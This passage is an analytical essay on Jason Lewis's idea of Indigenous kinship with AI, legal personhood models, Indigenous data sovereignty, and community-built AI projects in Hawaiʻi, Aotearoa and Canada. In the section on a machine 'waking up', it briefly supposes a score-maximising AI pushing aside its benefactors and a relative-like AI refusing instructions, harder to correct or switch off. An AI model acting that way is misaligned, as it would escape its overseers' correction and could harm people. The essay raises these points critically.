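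Calling the model kin could make this worse. A company that introduces its product as a member of the family may find it easier to blame the product for mistakes. The best reply in Lewis's work is a line from the position paper, quoted in *AI and relationships*, a University of British Columbia blog post: developers may think they are making a product or a tool, but "they are actually building a relationship to which they should attend". On this view, the duties begin with the maker. The comparison with family gives this view some support, since parents have to answer for what a small child does. But Lewis does not say who pays when an AI system does harm, or who has the authority to shut it down.

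*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society can separate and assign as needed, without first deciding whether an AI is conscious. One of its models is the ship. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay the people it has harmed, because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The other model is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of Māori struggle. The law recognises it as an ancestor. In Māori legal thought, the river has shaped the lives of the people around it, and they owe it guardianship in return.

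Lewis's idea of kinship with machines is closer to the treatment of the Whanganui River as an ancestor than to the treatment of a ship, because he talks mostly about what people owe to machines. But machines have manufacturers, who design them, sell access to them and can change their behaviour overnight. Nobody has that role for the river, so treating it as an ancestor does not release anyone from responsibility, whereas treating a machine as kin could release its manufacturer.

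The ship model may fill only part of the gap. Leibo and colleagues propose it mainly for AI agents that have no owner, or whose owner nobody can find, such as a system that earns enough to cover its server costs and keeps running after the person who set it up has died. A court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. That makes some sense if the system has money in an account. It would be a poor substitute for suing a company that is still in business, because the company could run another copy of a seized program, whereas a ship is valuable and cannot be copied. All four researchers work at Google DeepMind, so any extension of their proposal to systems whose makers are easy to find deserves close scrutiny.

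### Aunties, elders and people who say no

In early 2018 Pechawis and his wife invited friends to dinner, most of them Native and from several nations, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. Most of the guests opposed it, and the strength of some objections surprised him. One guest later wrote to him that AI was already an "exploitative, capitalist technology" and that this did not bode well. Pechawis called the guests' doubts well grounded and agreed that many Cree people would flatly refuse, but he still believes that the machines are kin in Cree understanding. Lewis described the same division to Digital Earth in 2021, saying that some communities are not interested in having AI as kin, while others argue that they have no choice because of the materials it is made from.

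In a related dispute, participants in the Honolulu workshops disagreed over whether to preserve elders' knowledge in "holographic aunties". On Radical AI, Lewis connected the opponents' fear of replacement to a tendency he sees in Western institutions to treat human bodies as slow and expensive, and to dislike that they talk back. Supporters answered that they intended to look after the people who carry the knowledge as well as the recordings. Lewis did not take a side. One of his own contributions to the position paper imagines a young Hawaiian who grows up with three AIs. He described it as an attempt to use what computers can do while keeping people present as both learners and teachers.

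Leibo and colleagues imagine something similar, a "digital elder" that tutors a community's children and advises its leaders for generations. They ask whether the young people might come to see it as an ancestor and feel a duty to care for it.

Researchers in Australia have since asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people about nearly the same idea. In *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) showed participants an AI-generated picture of an older Indigenous man in high-tech gear and asked whether an "AI Elder" could be useful, for example to people reconnecting with their culture. Participants bluntly asked who the Elder would speak for, who it would answer to and how it could have any real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell conclude that people trust Elders because of their relationships and accountability over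 time, and that AI cannot carry obligations in that way.

For *Relational Futures*, a small study, Carlson and Worrell surveyed 36 people and held yarning circles, a form of group discussion, with 22. They call the findings initial. The picture was also meant to provoke, and people might react differently to a system that a family builds around its own aunt, with her permission, than to a stranger in a headset. Still, the questions about who the system speaks for and who it answers to would apply there too, particularly after the aunt's death, when she could no longer correct it.

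Their objection is stronger against machines with authority than against kinship in general. Hawaiians count taro as an elder brother though it, too, cannot be held accountable, but taro does not advise anyone on cultural matters. A community that makes an AI system a relative can follow Goulet and decide what kind of relative it should be, and nothing in the essay requires people to respect its advice.

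*Been briefed* by elliottbledsoe.wtf (2026), a briefing on the same study, reports that Carlson and Worrell worry about "false relationality", in which AI replaces reciprocal relationships grounded in a culture. They also describe data centres as entangled with Country, the Aboriginal English term for land and everything that belongs to it. Kite argues from the same physical facts that people should approach AI as a relation, while Carlson and Worrell count those facts among AI's harms. The two views are compatible, because someone who regards the ground as an ancestor has more reason to object to what a data centre does to it.

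### Kin with a price

AI companions, chat programs that people treat as friends or partners, make the kinship argument harder to defend than it was in 2018. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) asks whether the state should recognise marriages between people and machines, with rights such as making medical decisions and inheriting without a will. Its concerns include the erosion of human kin networks and companies' exploitation of the intimacy they have engineered. Both also apply when a machine's owner encourages people to call it family.

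Lewis has a good answer here, because most AI companions would not be kin by the standards of the three traditions in the essay. The *huŋká* binds two people to a wider group of relatives and requires a great deal of those who enter it. Someone who downloads a companion alone and pays for it monthly has done nothing of the kind, and the company has given nothing away. But a company can still market its product as kin without any ceremony. Lewis seems to have seen this danger, since he asked Digital Earth's readers not to "cherry pick" Indigenous ideas, though he can do little to stop a company that does.

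*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* is about one institution, but an older objection concerns the essay's repeated comparison with slavery. *Robot Rights?* (2020) argues that anyone who talks about enslaving a robot has already implicitly treated it as human, and that human welfare should come first. The objection works against people who want rights for robots because robots resemble us, but less well against Kite, who gives stones standing as stones. Lewis and his co-authors also have a second reason for the comparison. They write that their own communities know what it is like for "scientist and preacher alike" to declare them non-human, and that treating the human-like as slaves debases every human relationship, including the master's. This claim about human character could be true even if no machine ever feels anything, but they do not show that ordering a chatbot about makes someone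 ruder to other people.

*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) accepts that machines' moral status is a legitimate question but warns that debating robot rights can divert attention from the harm AI does now. This is a fair warning about how researchers spend their time, but it applies less to Lewis than to most, because he came to the idea of kinship by thinking about biased systems and keeps returning to them. *The Cloud Weaving Model for AI development* (2025) offers some evidence that his ideas need not lead to a campaign for machine rights. It quotes the position paper's warning about relationships "akin to that of a master and slave", then looks for small-scale ways of developing AI that give communities more power.

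By contrast, *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) defends a relational view of moral standing. It argues that demanding proof of inner states before giving a system any moral consideration excludes every current AI by design and leaves people's relationships with AI ungoverned. It also says that AI systems have bodies, including data centres and energy grids, which is close to Kite's point about mines.

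The first half of this argument is weak, because excluding every current AI may be the right answer. The second half describes a real problem but does not show that machines need moral standing. *Alignment Is Not Enough* mentions the family that sued Character.AI, a companion service, in 2024 after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had spent long periods talking to its chatbot. The family did not need a theory of the chatbot's moral standing to sue, and a regulator could limit what companions say to children without one too.

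### If a machine wakes up

Lewis told Digital Earth that if AI ever has its "Great Awakening", he wants it to look around and think that people are "pretty okay" and have treated it well. He said that people need to get away from the idea that AI will wake up and hate them, and that one way to do this is not to treat it as a servant from the beginning. His remark about the awakening suggests he meant that better treatment would change the AI's attitude, though his wording could mean only that it would rid people of their fear.

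Two of the more dramatic lines in this material should not be credited to Lewis. The Good Robot's hosts say in their introduction that Western ways of building technology might lead to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but Lewis never mentions it in the interview. Adjacent quotes, without naming the speaker, a claim that people who build AI "in a completely good way" need not worry about a "cyborg monster" murdering everyone. The quotation ends a passage about Kite and is probably hers.

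Lewis does not explain how the way people treat a machine could shape what it wants. Politeness in an ordinary conversation does not change the underlying model, but it can have a lasting effect if the system stores memories of its users or the company later trains on the transcript. Models also learn from what people write about machines, so stories about robot slaves who revolt might teach a model that pattern. The most powerful form of treatment is training itself, in which developers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and even a respectful developer could reward the wrong behaviour.

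A machine that knew it had been treated well would not necessarily be grateful. People tend to repay kindness because they are social animals who grow up depending on one another. A system that aims to maximise its score could accurately record every kindness and still push its benefactors aside when they got in the way. Lewis expects a machine to judge its treatment as a person would, which is the kind of human-centred assumption that the essay criticises. The idea of an awakening is also hard to reconcile with Kite's section, in which a spirit comes from outside and the machine may have had one all along.

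Lewis also leaves unclear what AI should be, if not a servant. A relative can refuse a request. A system that can refuse instructions may be harder to misuse, but also harder to correct or switch off. Kinship allows for restraint, since families stop toddlers from running into the road, and Arista's idea of balance would presumably let people protect themselves. Lewis would need to say more about this before a developer could act on his advice.

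In the essay, Pechawis says he fears powerful, anonymous AIs that governments and corporations use to carry out large-scale plans based on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous people. He mentions Skynet only to say that it does not worry him. Treating government and corporate AIs kindly would do little to reduce the danger he describes, because they would be doing what their owners wanted.

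## Technology designed and governed by Indigenous communities

Pechawis's fear is about who owns AI, and Lewis's most practical proposal is to change that. He wants Indigenous communities to decide what engineers build for them, help build it, and keep control of the data.

On Radical AI, Lewis said he usually advises engineers to make technology "hyper-local" and to stay in relationship with the community instead of coming in briefly and leaving. He thinks developers should treat every community this way, Indigenous or not.

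Lewis wants communities involved before anyone decides what to build. On The Good Robot, he recounted a remark by a fellow panellist at a conference in Greece, who doubted that autonomous vehicles would have started with self-driving cars, rather than vehicles that move large numbers of people, if they had come from the Global South. A community that only tests a finished car can ask for changes "around the edges" but can't choose a different kind of vehicle, such as a bus.

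### What scale leaves out

Lewis understands why engineers like scale. He told Radical AI that young programmers have a magical moment when they realise three lines of code can instantly handle half a million cases. Silicon Valley then teaches them to look for more such moments. But a program that treats half a million cases alike has to ignore their differences. Lewis calls this "crushing difference" and says Indigenous communities have experienced it for five hundred years.

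Cost also discourages companies from serving small language communities. A translation system that took $1 million to build would cost one cent per user if it had 100 million users, but $500 per user for a language with 2,000 speakers. Lewis says hardly any technology makers want to work with communities this small, so the communities are training people to build systems themselves.

His main example is large technology companies, which he does not name, asking communities for their language data to automate translation. He objects that the community does the work while the company owns the product. He adds that the product is not good, because it ignores differences between the islands. A better product would fix the quality problem but make the ownership problem worse, since the community would have given away something more valuable.

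Krystal Tsosie, a Diné (Navajo) geneticist, sees a similar pattern in medicine. According to BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*, she told a Montreal audience in July 2026 that companies use data from Indigenous communities to develop healthcare that those communities then cannot get or afford. She wants samples and data to stay on ancestral lands, and she wants community members to set the research questions.

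Lewis's argument leaves unclear how local a technology needs to be. An app for all Hawaiians is local by Silicon Valley's standards, but it can still erase differences between Maui and the Big Island. Lewis himself uses "local" loosely. On The Good Robot, he included communities spread across the world, such as a Hawaiian in Montreal talking to a Cree person from Winnipeg and a Māori person in New Zealand. Lewis would let the community decide which differences are worth building for, but somebody would still have to speak for the community.

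Lewis denies that his argument is Luddite. He told The Good Robot that Indigenous people have survived by adapting to new technologies and inventing their own. He thinks they should adapt AI to suit them better for now, and learn to build systems "from the ground up" over the longer term. He admits that the first stage relies on mass-produced technology, which communities can modify and take apart.

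### Seven guidelines

The position paper turns this advice into seven guidelines, which take up about two and a half pages. In summary, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group asks developers to:

- design with a particular community, so that the system responds to local needs while staying connected to the wider world;
- build in the relationships between humans and non-humans, and let the community's protocols settle the AI's own place among them;
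- make the system accountable to the community first;
- base the rules for governing it on Indigenous protocols;
- recognise that all computing carries a culture with it;
- judge the ethics of the whole stack, from mining the materials to disposing of the hardware;
- respect Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to control data about them and drawn from their knowledge.

Some of these guidelines are harder to meet than they seem. Under the second, as quoted in *AI and relationships*, "understanding, supporting and encoding these relationships is a primary design goal", so a developer cannot add them at the end. A strict reading of the guideline on the stack would rule out almost every phone on the market.

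The guidelines are for anyone who wants to develop AI ethically, and P2P Foundation's *Guidelines for Indigenous-Centred AI Design* quotes their definition of "ethical" as "aligning with Indigenous perspectives". This definition looks circular and seems at odds with the position paper's introduction, which says there is no single Indigenous perspective. In practice, a developer cannot comply just by reading the list, and has to find a community and ask. Lewis seems to want this. He told Radical AI that the group labelled the guidelines "version one" because it expected communities to rewrite them to fit their own protocols.

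### Hua Kiʻi

The Honolulu app, Hua Kiʻi, is the best-documented attempt to work this way. The user takes a photograph (*kiʻi*), an off-the-shelf image recognition model identifies the object, and the app looks up the Hawaiian word (*hua ʻōlelo*) in a dictionary. Arista, Davison and colleagues report in their slides that they set a confidence threshold of 90%, though the app does not display the figure.

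The threshold applies only to identifying the object in the picture. A model can be 99% confident that the object is a backpack, and the app can still give a word for it that many users would never say. During development, according to Dragonfly's *Documenting indigenous perspectives on AI* (2019), two Hawaiians on the team had different words for "backpack", so they asked other Hawaiians on Facebook, "but they just got more words!"

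The team sensibly wanted users to be able to swipe through alternative results and send feedback, and wanted the app to choose a language based on the user's location. Offering several words would at least have kept the disagreement visible. The prototype did not include everything on their wish list.

Lewis told Radical AI that he was impressed by how the makers handled verification, including whom in the community they should ask whether a translation was correct. According to Dragonfly, however, Caleb Moses, a Māori member of the team, compiled the Hawaiian dictionary and a Cheyenne one partly by web scraping (using software to copy material from websites). He consulted local experts about which sources were useful, accessible and reliable, which is different from having them check each word.

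Years later, in Concordia University's *A new research program led by Concordia is Indigenizing artificial intelligence*, Lewis contrasted the ethical use of Indigenous data with "simply scraping the internet". Hua Kiʻi falls somewhere between the two. Moses asked people who knew the language, unlike a company that scrapes everything, but asking an expert whether a dictionary is reliable is different from asking its compilers whether an app may use it.

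The app can name only what its recognition model can identify, however complete its dictionary is. Hawaiian farmers have named hundreds of varieties of taro, but if the model has learned only one label for taro, the app can supply only one word. The app's makers chose the words, but whoever trained the model had already decided which things could be named. Lewis noticed this problem with lower layers when he was teaching people to make web pages.

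He concedes that the result looks much like other apps. The process, however, was different. Arista told the University of Hawaiʻi that she was proudest of the prototyping group, whose members worked, ate and went to the beach together. Yet the slides also describe the app as "easily extensible" to more Indigenous languages. Reusing the program with a different dictionary is a sensible way to save work, but it is also how scaling usually starts.

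### Fishponds, a programming language and a workshop at MIT

In 2019 Lewis discussed a harder case with Adjacent. People restoring Hawaiian fishponds, most of which fell out of use after colonisation, were trying to automate the counting of fish to reduce the fishmasters' workload. Murky water and refracted light make the fish difficult to detect. Fishmasters also know things that a count leaves out, such as a fish's age or which school it belongs to, which they learn through long experience with one pond.

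Lewis asked whether a model could learn from elder fishmasters, and how to keep the data with the people who would use it. These aims conflict slightly, because a model that had learned a fishmaster's judgement would be far more useful to the pond's next keeper but also a more attractive target for theft. A program that counts fish needs only pictures, and a leak would reveal only how many fish are in a pond.

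Lewis's plans for a Hawaiian AI were more ambitious. According to the University of Ottawa, he wanted to work with computer scientists on a "Kānaka AI" based on a Hawaiian understanding of how to live. It would combine the lessons of the position paper with the thinking behind Anuʻu Ōlelo, a Hawaiian-based programming language. He warned that a single design for all Indigenous peoples would repeat the mistake of trying to make one system fit everyone.

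A programming language could be Hawaiian in its vocabulary or in its structure. Replacing keywords such as "if" and "while" with Hawaiian words would make the language easier for Hawaiian speakers to learn, but the computer would carry out the same instructions. A deeper change would be to make relationships the basic unit, so that a programmer could not describe a fish without saying which pond it belonged to. Conventional languages let programmers record that relationship but do not require it. The University of Ottawa's summary does not specify which kind of language Anuʻu Ōlelo is.

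Lewis also tried the kind of collaboration he recommends. On The Good Robot, he described a workshop at MIT the previous autumn with Alan Corbiere, an Anishinaabe language keeper, Jim Glass, an MIT computer scientist who works on speech and language, and the artist Scott Benesiinaabandan. They were looking for ways for Indigenous and AI researchers' methods of producing knowledge to work together. Lewis called it "very, very prototype" and mentioned no results, so the workshop shows little more than that such people are willing to meet.

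### Abundant Intelligences

The research programme that followed has much more funding. *Indigenous-Led AI*, published by the Canadian government research funder SSHRC, reports a grant of more than $22 million. The New Frontiers in Research Fund chose the programme as one of six large projects. Lewis directs it with Hēmi Whaanga, a linguist at Massey University in New Zealand, and Mila is a partner.

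SSHRC counts 37 researchers from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community organisations. On the programme's website, Lewis and colleagues list 48 researchers from 13 universities and research institutes, and eight community organisations. The categories may be defined differently in the two lists. If they are the same, the academic side has grown while the community side has shrunk, which would be awkward for this programme.

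The work takes place in "pods", research groups that each belong to a particular place. In their 2024 article, Lewis and colleagues describe four and hope for at least six:

| Pod | Base | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi | Universities of Lethbridge and Western Ontario | Virtual environments that draw on stories, songs and poetry |
| Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina | University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu | Advice on soil health from Hawaiian practice and soil science |
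| Aotearoa | Wellington and Massey University | Māori-centred tools for language, health and kinship |
| Wíhaŋble S'a | Bard College, New York | Wearable devices and art made with dreams, led by Kite |

Every pod is supposed to go through six overlapping phases: understand, imagine, formalize, develop, implement and integrate. The plan is most likely to run into trouble in the "formalize" phase, because it requires putting a community's knowledge into a form that a machine can read. Lewis and his co-authors say that much of this knowledge resides in stories, songs and dance, and that it keeps the complexity of lived experience. If a chant connects a planting season with a valley and an ancestor, a database can easily store the season and the ancestor's name, but a farmer could not learn from it how to behave towards that ancestor. Knowledge holders may notice such losses when they test a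 prototype, but it may not be possible to repair them.

The programme follows two sets of Indigenous principles for data. OCAP, from Canada's First Nations, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, puts collective benefit first. Communities are to keep the rights to their cultural property, benefit directly from its use, and "share executive decision-making power" over it. "Share" is weaker than the "control" in OCAP, because a community that shares decisions can be overruled.

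Lewis and his co-authors acknowledge that partnerships may not last across so many cultures and institutions, that Western intellectual property law fits Indigenous knowledge badly, and that many communities doubt they should share anything with universities or companies. Sunaŵi, a wiki that grew out of a June 2026 workshop on AI and endangered languages, lists "earned mistrust" first among the reasons such conversations are difficult. Lewis told The Eastern Door that it is easy to say you will collaborate with an Indigenous community "and then not actually do it".

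They also list benefits that would remain even if the technical work fell short, including trained Indigenous researchers, a lasting network and new models for handling data. These benefits are worth having, but they make it hard to say what would count as failure.

By January 2025, Lewis had spent most of a year hiring staff and writing policies, which he called "plumbing". The programme's focus moves to building technology only in its last two years, from March 2027. Most of what it had made public by late 2026 was discussion and planning. This included the 2024 article, a Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi event in November 2024 on AI, language and power, and a contribution to *Tikanga in Technology* (2025), a report on Māori protocol and new technology. In August 2026 Jackson 2bears, one of the researchers, gave a talk on the programme's projects and those of his own organisation, as announced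 in MUTEK's *Land-Based AI Ecologies, presented by the Indigenous Screen Office* (2026). Finished systems are hard to find, which is consistent with the programme's schedule, but that schedule dates from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT was released.

### Two summers at Mila

Indigenous developers outside the programme have moved faster, and many of them met at Mila. The first gathering, in July 2025, was held with Abundant Intelligences and two other organisations (Animikii News River, 2025). One of its panels tried to define Indigenous AI. The second day covered data sovereignty, ethics, the environment and languages, according to the event schedule (Mila, 2025).

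Abundant Intelligences co-organised the second gathering, in July 2026, where ownership was much more prominent. Mila reports that participants repeatedly raised the need for Indigenous-owned infrastructure. Its draft schedule included a talk on how the conversation changes "when we own the stack" and a panel with investors on building Indigenous AI markets. Lewis had told Radical AI that capitalism "just eats everything", including the early hopes for the internet, so seeking independence through a market is risky, although communities that turn down investors still have to pay for servers.

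Both gatherings featured teams from Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, Mila's training programme. The 2025 winner, Buffalo in Motion, combined AI with GPS tracking, drones and soil samples to help restore buffalo herds, according to Mila's *The second cohort of Indigenous Pathfinders*. The 2026 winners were LandLens and SAI Cheese. LandLens helps Indigenous nations assess a proposed development by gathering data on how earlier projects have affected the land over decades. SAI Cheese gives advice on dental care and, BetaKit reports, stores health data locally.

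LandLens is close to what Lewis asks for, because it is useful to a nation that wants to refuse someone else's project. Fieldnote, another 2026 entry, is a more difficult case. It turns a social worker's rough lines into a full case note. Mila's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2026) explains the need by noting that Indigenous children are about 7% of Canada's children but more than half of those in foster care. The AI is optional and makes no decisions, but Lewis's point about security cameras still applies. Faster notes could give social workers more time to keep families together, or they could help the same system take children away more efficiently. These are prototypes from a seven-week course, and nobody yet knows which effect Fieldnote would have.

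### Chips, speakers and ownership

Keeping a tool on a community's own computers stops data from leaving but doesn't change the assumptions built into the model. If the lower layers of a system constrain everything above them, as Lewis argues, an Indigenous app on a commercial model has the same problem as Hua Kiʻi. Lewis proposes working down through the layers over time, but building "from the ground up" cannot include making advanced chips, because a factory costs billions of dollars and few companies in the world can run one. Most countries also depend on foreign chips, though, and are still considered self-governing.

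Lewis's claim that the shortage of data will push researchers towards new methods is still a hope. There is better evidence from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the programme's New Zealand pod. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the broadcaster released a speech recognition model for the Māori language in 2021. It has since worked with Hawaiian language organisations on Lauleo, an app that records people reading Hawaiian phrases aloud. Most of the recordings came from a reading competition in February 2025, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025).

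People will read aloud for a project they regard as their own, which gives a trusted broadcaster an advantage over a richer company. This supports Lewis's claim that staying in relationship makes for better engineering as well as better manners. But some language communities have no organization that could compete with a company. Māori and Hawaiian have broadcasters, schools and thousands of speakers, while a language with a dozen elderly speakers has none of these, and its community may prefer to spend its money on teaching children.

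Te Hiku's speech recognition does the same job as a large company's, so the objection that a different process may produce a similar product is partly true. The objection matters less than it seems to, because ownership still determines who decides what happens when a company asks to buy the recordings or an elder wants a word changed.

Indigenous governance can also mean rejecting a technology altogether. Shani Gwin, an entrepreneur who presented her company's AI tool at the 2026 gathering, told The Canadian Press in *Create change why these Indigenous entrepreneurs are leaning into AI* (2026) that she would happily walk away from it if Indigenous communities did not like it. However, her first outside tester is Telus, a large telecommunications company, and walking away will be harder once a customer of that size depends on the product.
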